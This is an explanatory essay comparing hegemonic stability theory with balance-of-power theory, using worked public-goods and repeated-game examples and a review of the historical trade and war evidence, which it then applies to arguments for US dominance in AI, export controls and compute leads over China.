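# Hegemonic Stability Theory and the Balance of Power in Arguments about AI Order

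## What hegemonic stability theory says and how it differs from balance of power

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that an open and stable international order depends on a dominant state, or hegemon, and weakens as the hegemon declines. Balance-of-power theory is the claim that states preserve their independence by arming or allying against any state that threatens to dominate them. Its proponents therefore worry most about a world that one state dominates, whereas proponents of hegemonic stability theory worry most about a world without a hegemon.

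In hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon is a state that has far more power than any other and is able and willing to set and enforce international rules. The usual examples are Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Both hegemonic stability theory and balance of power theory come from the study of international relations and predate the debate about artificial intelligence, but the same disagreement has surfaced there. People who want the United States to dominate AI often reason as hegemonic stability theorists do, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, has more in common with the balance of power. Few people making these arguments cite either theory, so the connection is an interpretation.

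The political scientist Robert Keohane named hegemonic stability theory in a 1980 paper, though he did not accept the theory. According to Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin had already worked out the idea. All three wrote in the years around the collapse of Bretton Woods, the postwar monetary system that tied other currencies to the dollar, when many Americans thought their country's dominance was ending. In Keohane's summary, the theory links dominance by a single country to strong regimes, meaning the rules, norms and procedures that states follow in one area such as trade.

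### Who pays for order in a crisis

Kindleberger, who helped draft the Marshall Plan for American aid to Europe after the Second World War before he became an academic, argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because no country was in charge of the world economy. When trade and credit break down, he argued, some country has to keep its market open to goods that nobody else will buy. It also has to keep making long-term loans abroad, preferably lending more when business is bad, and in a panic supply short-term cash to borrowers whom everyone else has stopped trusting.

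In the 1930s no country did any of this reliably. Kindleberger (1988) recounts the events in *The 1930s and the 1980s*. After the crash of October 1929, New York banks cut off credit to commodity dealers, and the prices of imports such as coffee, copper and rubber fell by 10 to 25 percent. The countries that exported them badly needed buyers, but in June 1930 President Hoover signed the Hawley-Smoot tariff over the protests of 1,028 economists, and some forty countries retaliated. Foreign lending had also fallen, with new issues of foreign bonds in the United States down to $80 million in the third quarter of 1929. New issues recovered to $430 million by the second quarter of 1930, but confidence did not recover.

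Then, in May 1931, a wave of financial failures began in Austria and spread to Germany, Britain and Japan. The Bank for International Settlements tried to raise rescue loans for Austria, but it was new and far too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the money, but in Kindleberger's view had not yet recognised their international responsibilities. He therefore concluded that Britain was unable to stabilise the system and the United States was unwilling. However, a summary of the book in Kirkus Reviews (1973) described Britain as also choosing to turn away from leadership, towards the Commonwealth and the freedom to manage its own currency.

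Kindleberger thought the stabiliser had to be one country rather than a committee, partly because a committee is too slow. He wrote in 1988 that a lender of last resort may have to act within hours, and the International Monetary Fund takes much longer than that to make decisions. Central banks can lend one another currency quickly, but the arrangement needs leadership from the banks with strong currencies, and one of them can undermine it by holding back. In "Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy" (1981), he argued more generally that the danger was too little power in the world economy rather than too much, with many countries waiting for another to take responsibility.

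This argument rests on a problem with public goods. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one user's enjoyment does not reduce. If a leading country halts a banking panic, countries that contributed nothing to the rescue benefit too. So each country has a reason to free ride, or enjoy the good without helping to provide it.

Arithmetic shows why a dominant state might solve the problem. Suppose a public good costs 10 and yields 20 in all, and that states share the benefit in proportion to their size. A state with 60 percent of the benefit gains 12, so it will pay the whole 10 itself and still come out 2 ahead. If the largest state has only 40 percent, it gains 8, which is less than the cost, so neither it nor any smaller state will pay alone. No one provides the good, although it would have left the world as a whole 10 better off.

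In general, a state will pay alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which in this case is one half. Economists call a group with such a member a "privileged group", a term Gowa uses in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. On this reading, hegemonic stability theory is the claim that the world has order if and only if it is a privileged group.

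A leader's decline may do no visible damage for a long time and then do a lot at once. In the example, a leader whose share slips from 60 percent to 51 keeps paying, but at 49 percent its gain is 9.8, less than the 10 it pays, so it stops. The leader also has an obvious motive to make the others contribute, by threats if necessary, because even at 60 percent it nets only 2 while the free riders collect 8 for nothing. Kindleberger's leader accepts this imbalance as part of its responsibility. Cohen calls this the benevolent version of the theory and contrasts it with a harsher one, in which the hegemon uses its position to serve its own security, at the expense of others if need be.

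The whole calculation assumes that states cannot simply agree to split the bill. Critics of the theory have gone after exactly that assumption.

### Why a dominant state wants open trade

In their version of hegemonic stability theory, Krasner and Gilpin accepted the public-goods argument but put more weight on how economic exchange affects the power of states (Webb and Krasner, 1989, *Hegemonic Stability Theory*).

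Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, asked why free trade has been rare when economists have long taught that it makes countries richer. He wrote that either policy makers are dense or they want things besides income. He listed four aims: national income, economic growth, political power and social stability. How open trade affects each aim depends on a country's size and level of development.

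The gain in political power is the least obvious. Krasner measured power by which country would suffer more if trade stopped. If trade makes up a tenth of a large country's economy and half of a small neighbour's, the large country can credibly threaten to stop trading but the neighbour cannot. Open trade therefore gives a large, advanced economy leverage. Such an economy also copes better with the upheaval from trade, because less of it depends on foreign markets and its skilled workers can move between industries more easily. Open trade raises its income too and, at least while it is pulling ahead technologically, speeds up its growth.

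Krasner thought that, over the long run, openness can give a hegemon's competitors the knowledge to build their own industries, and that only a state that keeps inventing new industries stays ahead of them. He therefore expected open trade while a hegemon is rising, but was much less sure of it afterwards.

Other countries still have to join the open system. Small states generally choose openness because they gain so much from trade and would have little political power under any arrangement. Middle-sized states need persuading. Britain offered continental farmers a growing market in 1846 by abolishing the Corn Laws, which had protected domestic grain. Louis Napoleon signed the 1860 tariff treaty with Britain more to strengthen relations than to increase trade, and other European states followed with treaties of their own. In India, Britain used force. After 1945 the United States could offer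 its allies military protection, which Krasner considered an overwhelming incentive to join an open system. It also let western Europe and Japan discriminate against outside goods to keep them on its side in the Cold War. Giving up some openness for security fits the harder version of the theory better than Kindleberger's.

Krasner claimed that free trade is most likely when there is a hegemon, but his own historical test only partly supported this. He thought free trade was also fairly likely among many small, highly developed states, though they might struggle to agree on a trusted international currency.

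### How dominance wears out

Krasner had noticed that openness can help a hegemon's competitors, and Gilpin (1981) made the rise of competitors the centre of his theory in *War and Change in World Politics*. He borrowed his method from economics and treated states as if they weighed costs against benefits. A state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and it keeps expanding until the costs of expanding further equal the benefits. The system is in equilibrium when no powerful state thinks it would benefit overall from changing it.

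The cycle begins with victory in a hegemonic war, Gilpin's term for a war that determines which state or states will govern the system. The peace settlement redraws territory, and the victors make rules that suit their interests. At this point the rules match the distribution of power. A government that wanted to overturn them would have to fight the state that has just won, so most governments settle their differences by negotiation. Smaller conflicts continue within the order. The 1814 settlement at the Congress of Vienna, for example, survived such limited wars for decades.

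Gilpin assumed that once expansion stops, the cost of maintaining the order tends to grow faster than the economy that supports it. The hegemon has to keep up its forces and protect its allies, who are happy to let it pay. Its citizens get used to prosperity and consume more of the national income, which leaves less for the investment that made the country strong.

Meanwhile, rivals can adopt the hegemon's weapons and industrial methods without having to invent them, and they do not pay for policing the system, so they grow faster. In a later essay, "The Theory of Hegemonic War", Gilpin traced this idea back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, and called the uneven growth of power the driving force of international relations.

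Eventually military and economic strength shift to other states, while territory, prestige and the terms of trade still reflect the outcome of the last great war. A rising state becomes strong enough to contest rules that others wrote. The hegemon can try to raise more resources, shed commitments, or attack before the challenger grows stronger. Gilpin allowed that the two sides might settle the matter peacefully, but thought that war had been the main way of resolving such conflicts throughout history. The victor then writes new rules, and the cycle starts again.

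Britain's history fits the theory's account of how a hegemon declines, but fits poorly with its account of the challenge that follows. By Krasner's figures, Britain's share of world trade was more than twice that of the next-largest trader in 1880, but only 1.2 times as large in 1913. The next-largest trader in 1913 was the United States, whose economy had grown to more than double Britain's. Yet it was Germany that fought Britain for the leadership, and the United States never did. The state that overtakes a hegemon may therefore not be hostile, and the challenge may come from a different state.

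Gilpin offered a plausible account of recurring patterns and said it could not predict particular events. Many of his contemporaries thought nuclear weapons and economic interdependence had made a great war much less likely, but Gilpin held that the fundamentals of international politics had not changed since Thucydides. If he was wrong, the earlier steps of the cycle could all still happen without leading to a hegemonic war. The Cold War ended without such a war, but that doesn't settle the question, because the Soviet Union was a failing challenger that collapsed before it had overtaken the United States.

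### Why states resist a dominant power

Kenneth Waltz started from the same premise as Gilpin, that states have no government above them, but he feared a very different outcome. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that each state must look after its own safety because it cannot count on anyone else to do so. Balances of power require only that there is no higher authority and that states want to survive, so they can form without any state aiming for one. Waltz compared the process to a market, in which the separate decisions of buyers and sellers produce a price that none of them chose.

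Waltz's approach is called neorealism. His essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* contrasts it with the older realism of Hans Morgenthau, who had traced the struggle for power to human desires. Waltz thought the cause was the situation states are in, which would lead even well-meaning governments to compete.

A state can balance by building up its own economy and armed forces or by finding allies. When one state pulls ahead, Waltz expected the others to join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. The coalitions against Napoleon are the textbook case. The public-goods argument gives smaller states a reason to welcome a hegemon that keeps markets open and halts panics, but Waltz's argument gives them a reason to fear even a generous hegemon, because nothing outside it guarantees that it will stay generous.

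Waltz, a theorist of balancing, thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, even though several offer more potential resistance to an aggressor. With several great powers, each has to guess who threatens whom and who will step in. Some may hang back in the hope that another will resist the aggressor for them. Others get dragged into wars by allies they cannot risk losing. Germany was tied to Austria-Hungary in this way in 1914. With only two, each knows where the danger comes from and that it must deal with it itself. Each also depends less on its allies. In 1956 the United States could oppose the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal without fearing that a quarrel with its allies would leave it exposed to the Soviet Union.

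Two great powers also tend to overreact to each other. Each treats any gain by the other as its own loss and rushes to counter it, even in places of little importance. This wastes money and leads to limited wars, which harm the countries where they are fought, but Waltz regarded it as a lesser evil than miscalculation among many powers, because miscalculation can lead to a general war.

Waltz partly agreed with Kindleberger. In the same book he argued that great powers are more likely to take on tasks that benefit the whole system when they are few and much stronger than everyone else, because they then have a larger stake in how the system works. This is close to the reasoning behind the privileged group, but Waltz didn't conclude that a single state should be left to dominate.

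The two theories disagree most sharply about what happens when two leading states become roughly equal in power. Gilpin sees this as the dangerous moment, because the challenger is now strong enough to contest rules that still favour the incumbent. Waltz thinks two roughly equal powers restrain each other, and that the danger comes when one grows too strong for the other to restrain. A policy maker who accepts Gilpin's account will therefore want to keep the leading state's advantage wide, while one who accepts Waltz's will expect a wide lead to provoke resistance.

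### Three meanings of stability

Writers on both sides say that their preferred arrangement is "stable", and they do not always mean the same thing.

Kindleberger and Krasner had open exchange in mind. Krasner counts the world as more open when tariffs fall, when trade makes up a growing share of national income, and when countries trade less within closed regional blocs. None of these is a direct measure of war.

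Someone else may mean the absence of war between great powers. According to Levy's *War and Peace*, such wars broke out about once a decade on average over the past five centuries, but they have become much rarer, with only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War.

A third meaning of stability is the durability of the order. Gilpin called a system stable when no state thought it profitable to change it. Waltz called a system stable if it remained without a central government and kept about the same number of great powers. An order can be durable in either sense and still contain a good deal of fighting.

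In many historical cases, the three did not occur together. Between 1900 and 1913, trade grew as a share of national income for every major trading state except the United States, and the First World War followed immediately. During the Cold War, the two great powers avoided fighting each other directly and their rivalry lasted for more than four decades, but the Soviet Union and its satellites traded largely among themselves. A balance-of-power theorist can fairly count those decades as a success. A hegemonic stability theorist can too, because tariffs fell and trade grew in the American half of the world. The two theorists are judging success by different outcomes, so evidence that a dominant state kept markets open does not by itself show that it kept the peace.

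## Whether order needs a dominant power

The public-goods argument for a hegemon assumes that nobody will provide order if the largest state will not do so alone. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) disputed this assumption, pointing out that the theory requires order to be a public good and states to be unable to provide it together. The first condition restricts the theory to a limited range of issues, and Snidal thought the second was likely to fail even within that range.

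### Splitting the bill

In another case, the same good costs 10 and yields 20, but one state receives 40 percent of the benefit, another receives 30 percent, and many small states share the rest. Neither of the two larger states will pay for the good alone, because they gain only 8 and 6. Together they gain 14, so they can split the cost of 10 and come out 4 ahead. If they divide the cost in proportion to their benefits, the larger pays about 5.7 and nets 2.3, while the smaller pays about 4.3 and nets 1.7.

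These two states form a k-group, the smallest group that gains by supplying a public good even if all others free ride. A hegemon is a k-group with one member. Neither state can free ride on the other, because the good disappears if either withdraws. The larger state, for example, would save 5.7 by withdrawing but lose a benefit worth 8.

Agreement is harder when the group has more members than it needs to supply the good. Suppose the remaining 30 percent of the benefit goes to a single state instead of many small ones. Any two of the three can now supply the good, and the third benefits without contributing, so each has a reason to hold back and hope the other two will act. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, found the same difficulty in a formal model. Several leaders can jointly supply the good, but more than one combination of leaders is stable, and states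 disagree about which to choose because each would rather leave the task to others. Snidal's argument therefore shows that order without a hegemon is possible, but it does not answer Kindleberger's worry that in a banking panic the money has to arrive within hours.

If other states can share the cost, a declining leader may also keep paying. The leader that stopped paying when its share fell to 49 percent was only 0.2 short of breaking even. If the other states together contribute slightly more than 0.2, the leader will continue to pay.

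Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off. This could happen, for example, if a hegemon acting alone buys too little of the good. Suppose a second instalment costs another 10 and yields 15. A hegemon with 60 percent of the benefit gains only 9, so it won't pay for the instalment alone, and if the other states are all tiny, it has no obvious partner. If the hegemon's share falls to 40 percent and a second state's grows to 30, the two together gain 10.5, enough to cover the cost, and the world gains a net 5. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal had defended his claim badly but built a different model that supported it.

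Snidal also distinguished a benevolent hegemon, which lets others free ride, from a coercive one, which makes them contribute, as a government collects taxes. If a hegemon with 60 percent of the benefit forces the others to contribute their proportional share, which is 4, it nets 6 instead of 2, and they net 4 instead of 8. But a state that can collect 4 may be able to collect 9, which would leave the others worse off than if there were no order. Evidence that a hegemon maintained order therefore does not establish that the other states benefited from it.

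States can withhold many benefits of international order from outsiders, so these benefits are not public goods. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and a country that rejects the rules of the trade regime can lose the low tariffs that come with them. The possibility of exclusion makes free riding less attractive and a hegemon less necessary. Hausken and Plümper add that exclusion itself takes resources, since somebody has to watch for violations and enforce the penalty. Open trade therefore falls between a public good and a private one.

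### How cooperation can outlast a hegemon

Even if states agree to share a burden, each may be tempted to break its promise later. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) tried to explain why states often keep these promises. He deliberately accepted the realists' premise that governments are rational and selfish, but argued that the realists' pessimism about cooperation does not follow from it.

He started with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments have agreed to keep their tariffs low, and each can comply or cheat. If both comply, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In a single round, each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 1 instead of 3.

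Repetition can change the result. Let *d* be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one, and suppose that a government which cheats once will never again find its partner willing to cooperate. The two choices are then worth:

- Always complying: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- Cheating now: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one gains nothing by cheating. A lower *d* can mean that the government is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

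Keohane used slightly different payoffs, which give the same threshold. He also relied on a milder form of retaliation, tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown that tit for tat does well in many settings when players care enough about the future.

The same arithmetic shows why monitoring matters. If a government can cheat undetected for one extra round, it collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Poor monitoring will therefore lead some governments to break an agreement they would otherwise have honoured.

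Keohane argued that regimes are useful mainly because they supply this kind of information. He compared diplomacy to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer less for both, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments likewise turn down worthwhile agreements when they cannot judge whether a partner is sincere. A regime gives them a standard for judging one another's conduct, and regular meetings let officials learn what their counterparts are likely to do. It also makes bargaining easier, because governments need not negotiate the basic rules again for each dispute and can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

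Linking issues also discourages cheating. Keohane imagined a government under pressure from its manufacturers to restrict imports of nuts and bolts. The restriction might be worthwhile if that issue stood alone, but the country could lose access to foreign markets for its semiconductors as a result.

Keohane thought retaliation was unreliable. Punishing a violator burdens the state that does it, so each injured state would prefer that another act, and the free-rider problem returns. By his account, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively. He put more weight on reputation, because a government that breaks its word is itself harmed when others become reluctant to deal with it. Reputation does little, however, to restrain violations that nobody can see.

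A realist can reply that the payoffs leave out what states care about most. Joseph Grieco argued in "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" (1988) that states worry about falling behind their partners as well as about their own gains. Suppose a government adds half of any lead over its partner to its own payoff and subtracts half of any deficit. Cheating while its partner cooperates then yields 7.5 instead of 5, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. If the government counts the whole gap, the threshold rises to about 0.78. Cooperation is still possible, but it takes more patience, and the gap will matter more to a government the more it fears that its partner will become an enemy.

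Keohane's argument is strongest for the advanced market economies he mostly wrote about, many of which were allies under American military protection. He noted that cooperation is easier where force is of little use, because a sudden attack cannot then end the relationship. Military rivals lack that assurance, and a state that expects to win decisively by cheating need not fear later retaliation.

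### Founding an order and keeping it

Keohane conceded much to the theory he was criticising. He wrote that hegemony often plays "an important role, even a crucial one" in creating regimes, and that the main economic regimes of his day had been built under American leadership. But he argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Before a regime exists, governments lack the information and contacts that would help them agree on one. Once it exists, it supplies both, and governments may keep rules they would no longer choose because replacing them would be so difficult.

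The repeated game fits this claim. When *d* is above 0.5, lasting cooperation is stable, but so is permanent cheating, since no state gains by being the only one to comply. A hegemon may move states from cheating to cooperation, which can then continue after the hegemon declines.

Keohane thought regimes could also start in other ways. One is a crisis: the oil crisis of the 1970s led to the International Energy Agency, through which oil-importing countries agreed to share supplies in an emergency. He also thought that old regimes create trust that governments can use to build new ones. Neither route does much to help states that have no regime to build on and have not yet suffered a crisis.

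John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), explained why a hegemon might want its order to outlast its dominance. The winner of a great war knows that its advantage will shrink. If it accepts limits on its power while it is strong, weaker states have less reason to fear it and more reason to join institutions that will still protect its interests after it declines. Over time, governments and firms organise themselves around the rules, which makes the order harder to leave. The order can therefore keep its support as power shifts to rivals, unlike the one Gilpin describes.

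A state strong enough to found an order is usually strong enough to break its rules. The United States followed the Bretton Woods rules for years, although they somewhat limited its freedom of action, then abandoned them unilaterally in August 1971. Waltz's warning that nothing outside a hegemon guarantees its restraint also applies here. Institutions can make the consequences of breaking a promise worse, but the strongest state is best able to withstand them.

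### What the record of trade shows

Krasner tested the link between hegemony and open trade in six periods between 1820 and the early 1970s. He measured openness by tariffs, trade as a share of national income, and the concentration of trade within regional blocs. For the blocs, he used an index that compares the trade between two partners with what their shares of world trade would predict. He measured the leading state's position by its income per person, the size of its economy, and its shares of world trade and investment.

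| Period | Leading state | Trade | Does the theory fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | More open | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, declining | Somewhat less open | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | More open | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States, now the largest economic power | Less open | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States, dominant | More open | Yes |
| 1960 to early 1970s | United States, declining | More open | Not fully |

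Three of the six fit. If each period could only be open or closed, tossing a coin would on average do as well.

Even the periods that fit the theory have weak points. Between 1880 and 1900 Britain lost ground in income per person and the size of its economy, but its share of world trade remained more than twice its nearest rival's, and its lead in foreign investment grew slightly. Krasner himself traced the period's new tariffs to cheap grain from the American Midwest. After 1945 tariffs fell as the theory predicts, but trade was more regionally concentrated in 1954 than in 1938 in all four trading relationships for which he reported the regional index.

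It is also doubtful whether Britain was a hegemon by the usual definition. Around 1880, when British power peaked by Krasner's account, Britain's economy was only about four-fifths the size of America's. Britain led the world in trade and finance but could not make the United States lower its tariffs.

The interwar period is the hardest for the theory to explain. The United States came out of the First World War as the strongest economic power, then raised its tariffs in 1922 and 1930. Krasner observed that its lead was modest. Its share of world trade was 26 percent larger than the next country's, a much smaller margin than Britain's in the late nineteenth century. The small lead may explain why the United States did not open the world economy, but it does not explain why the country helped to close it.

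Krasner answered that a state's trade policy lags behind changes in its power. A trade policy strengthens the groups that profit from it, and they defend it after it has stopped serving the state. Free trade enriched the City of London and ruined many of the British farmers who would have wanted protection. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built up industries that depended on them, and Congress gave those industries easy access to trade decisions. It took the Depression to shift more power over trade to the president. Krasner concluded that states usually change course only after a shock, such as the potato famine that prompted Britain to repeal the Corn Laws.

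The amendment that policy can trail power by decades is plausible, and it agrees with Keohane's view that arrangements outlive the conditions that produced them. It also weakens the theory. If the length of the delay depends on domestic politics and the timing of the next disaster, very few trade records would count against the claim that hegemony produces openness.

A better test is what the supposed hegemon did. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, complained that the theory had never specified how a hegemon creates and maintains a regime. If it does so with rewards and threats, Britain should have used them to bring down foreign tariffs. McKeown found that Britain's behaviour was generally inconsistent with the theory, and proposed other explanations for the changes in tariffs. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, for example, it opened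 its grain market without requiring other countries to open theirs, and so gave up its best means of bargaining for lower tariffs. It also kept its market open when Germany and France later raised their tariffs. Britain may have led by example, but that is a much weaker form of control than the enforcement that the harsher version of the theory describes.

### Whether one dominant power keeps the peace

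The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the world's only great power. Waltz expected this unipolarity to be short-lived. In "Structural Realism after the Cold War" (2000), he called it the least durable of international arrangements, partly because a dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad, and partly because he still expected other states to restore a balance, though he did not say when.

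William Wohlforth argued in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999) that American power was both durable and good for peace. In his view, wars over leadership begin when a challenger thinks it can win, and the American lead was too large for any state to think so. Earlier leading states had been strong in some respects and weak in others. Britain, for example, was strong at sea but weak on land, whereas the United States led in economic, military and technological power at once. Other major states also had less reason to fight one another, since the side that the United States supported would probably win.

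Wohlforth replied to Waltz that balancing becomes harder once a state is far enough ahead. A coalition against the United States would need several states to act together, and each would be tempted to leave the expense to the others. Geography makes this harder still, because the possible challengers are mostly close to one another in Europe and Asia, and one that armed itself against the distant United States would frighten its neighbours first.

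In the two decades after 1991, major powers formed no military alliance against the United States, which is what one would expect from Wohlforth's argument. Waltz could still reply that they would balance against the United States later. But a prediction without a date is hard to test and gives little guidance to a government planning for the next ten years.

Nuno Monteiro, in "Unrest Assured" (2011), accepted that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, since by definition it has only one, but argued that it produces other wars. A small state threatened by the dominant state cannot turn to another great power for protection, as it could under bipolarity. It may therefore arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent this. The danger exists even when the dominant state only wants to preserve the status quo, and it grows if that state tries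 to change the status quo in its own favour. If the dominant state withdraws from a region, the countries there may fight one another.

Monteiro counted the United States as at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. On his figures, great powers spent 59 percent of their years at war under unipolarity, compared with 16 percent under bipolarity and 18 percent under multipolarity. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the unipolar figure describes one very active state, while the others are averages that include less active ones. A fairer comparison is with the United States during the Cold War, when it fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from about 1965 to 1973. Those wars took up roughly 30 percent of the Cold War, about half the later rate.

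Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be largely right, because Wohlforth was mainly concerned with war among the major powers and Monteiro with wars between the dominant power and much weaker states. War among major powers is far more destructive, so someone who wants above all to avoid a world war could accept Monteiro's evidence and still prefer unipolarity. Governments of small states on bad terms with the dominant power would have reason to disagree.

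Neither side has many historical cases. Modern history has one clearly unipolar system, and the absence of war between major powers in its first two decades proves little. At the twentieth century's rate of three great-power wars in a hundred years, a twenty-year period has a better than even chance of having none. The superpowers also avoided war with each other during the Cold War, and nuclear weapons could explain the peace in both periods.

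The evidence on trade is nearly as weak. Krasner's six periods follow the rise and decline of only two leading states, so they are not six independent trials. American dominance after 1945 also coincided with the Soviet threat and the memory of the Depression, and governments might have opened their markets because of either one.

A few cases can refute a sweeping claim. Trade grew between 1900 and 1913 while Britain's lead was shrinking, which counts against the idea that trade always becomes less open as a hegemon declines. American policy in the 1920s shows that the state with the most economic power does not necessarily provide an open order. Both examples are consistent with the weaker claim that a hegemon makes such an order more likely, but two hegemons are far too few to show how much more likely.

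## The argument for American dominance in AI

The argument for American dominance in AI has three premises:

1. The United States can win a large lead over China and keep it.
2. A large lead would let it set rules for AI and take more care over safety.
3. It would use that position in ways that also benefit other countries.

A country that met all three conditions would be a hegemon much like the one Kindleberger wanted. This comparison is an interpretation, and several of the argument's main proponents want a coalition of democracies to lead rather than the United States alone.

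### How its proponents make the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Aschenbrenner concludes that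 the United States must build superintelligence first and then enforce safety norms on everyone else. He writes that "we owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence," a view close to hegemonic stability theory.

In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, there would at least temporarily be a "unipolar world" in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models. He borrowed the term from international relations. He was unsure that this world would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

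Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models, and this lead attracts partners whose business and political support then extend it. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres spread across poorer countries. To bring about the first future, Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports, stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad.

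American policy has much the same goals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and an accompanying executive order promoted exports of American AI in packages of chips, models and software. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership with countries including Japan, South Korea and Britain to secure the supply chains behind AI. Policy towards China has been less steady. That month President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips there, although his officials had spent much of the year defending chip controls. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* warned against mistaking the Action Plan for strategic clarity, because rival factions were still fighting over each decision.

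### Whether the United States can keep a large lead

The size of the American lead depends on the measure. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. The lead in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is far larger. Former Pentagon official Colin Kahl writes in *Foreign Affairs* that American firms have about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the advantage at about 9 to 1. Anthropic cites an estimate that it would be about 11 to 1 if the United States strengthened its controls.

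A ninefold advantage in compute makes research less than nine times as fast. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The American lab can use the extra compute to run more experiments at once and to run more AI systems as researchers. But many experiments cannot start until researchers have the results of earlier ones, so Parrack estimates that, if both labs had equally capable AI, the American lab's research would be only about 1.9 times as fast.

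An invented example illustrates why the gain shrinks. Suppose a research programme takes 100 weeks, including 34 weeks of steps that must be done in sequence. With 3.5 times the compute, the other 66 weeks of work take about 19, but the sequential steps still take 34, so the programme takes about 53 weeks and runs about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack's estimate does not necessarily assume this split.

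A lab that kept up this pace would do almost 23 months of its rival's research in a year, so it could start the year level and finish it nearly 11 months ahead, close to the lower end of Anthropic's target. The actual lead is smaller, which Anthropic blames on two workarounds. Chinese labs smuggle in chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they distil American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic says distillation lets them "free-ride" on American research, as Gilpin expected the rivals of any hegemon to do.

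Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from restrictions on them, but it is not the only source for the claim about chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The rental route has since narrowed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", November 2026), a rule now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

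The lead in compute looks safer than the lead in models, because a spy can copy a model overnight but cannot copy a data centre. Parrack calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" as long as American labs remain open to theft by foreign states. But the 3.5-fold edge in compute is between single labs, so a Chinese project that combined four labs the size of the smaller one would have more compute than the American leader. The United States could pool its compute too, but its labs are fierce competitors.

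In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could make enough of its own chips and electricity would be the main limit on the largest projects. So far chips have held China back more than he expected. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Aschenbrenner may still prove right about electricity, which China can add much faster than the United States.

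The compute lead also belongs to several countries. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips themselves. If the controls on China would fail without Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation, the states that maintain them form a k-group in which the United States is only the largest member. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and that only a coalition can. The United States could therefore lose the lead by alienating its allies, even if China made no technical advances.

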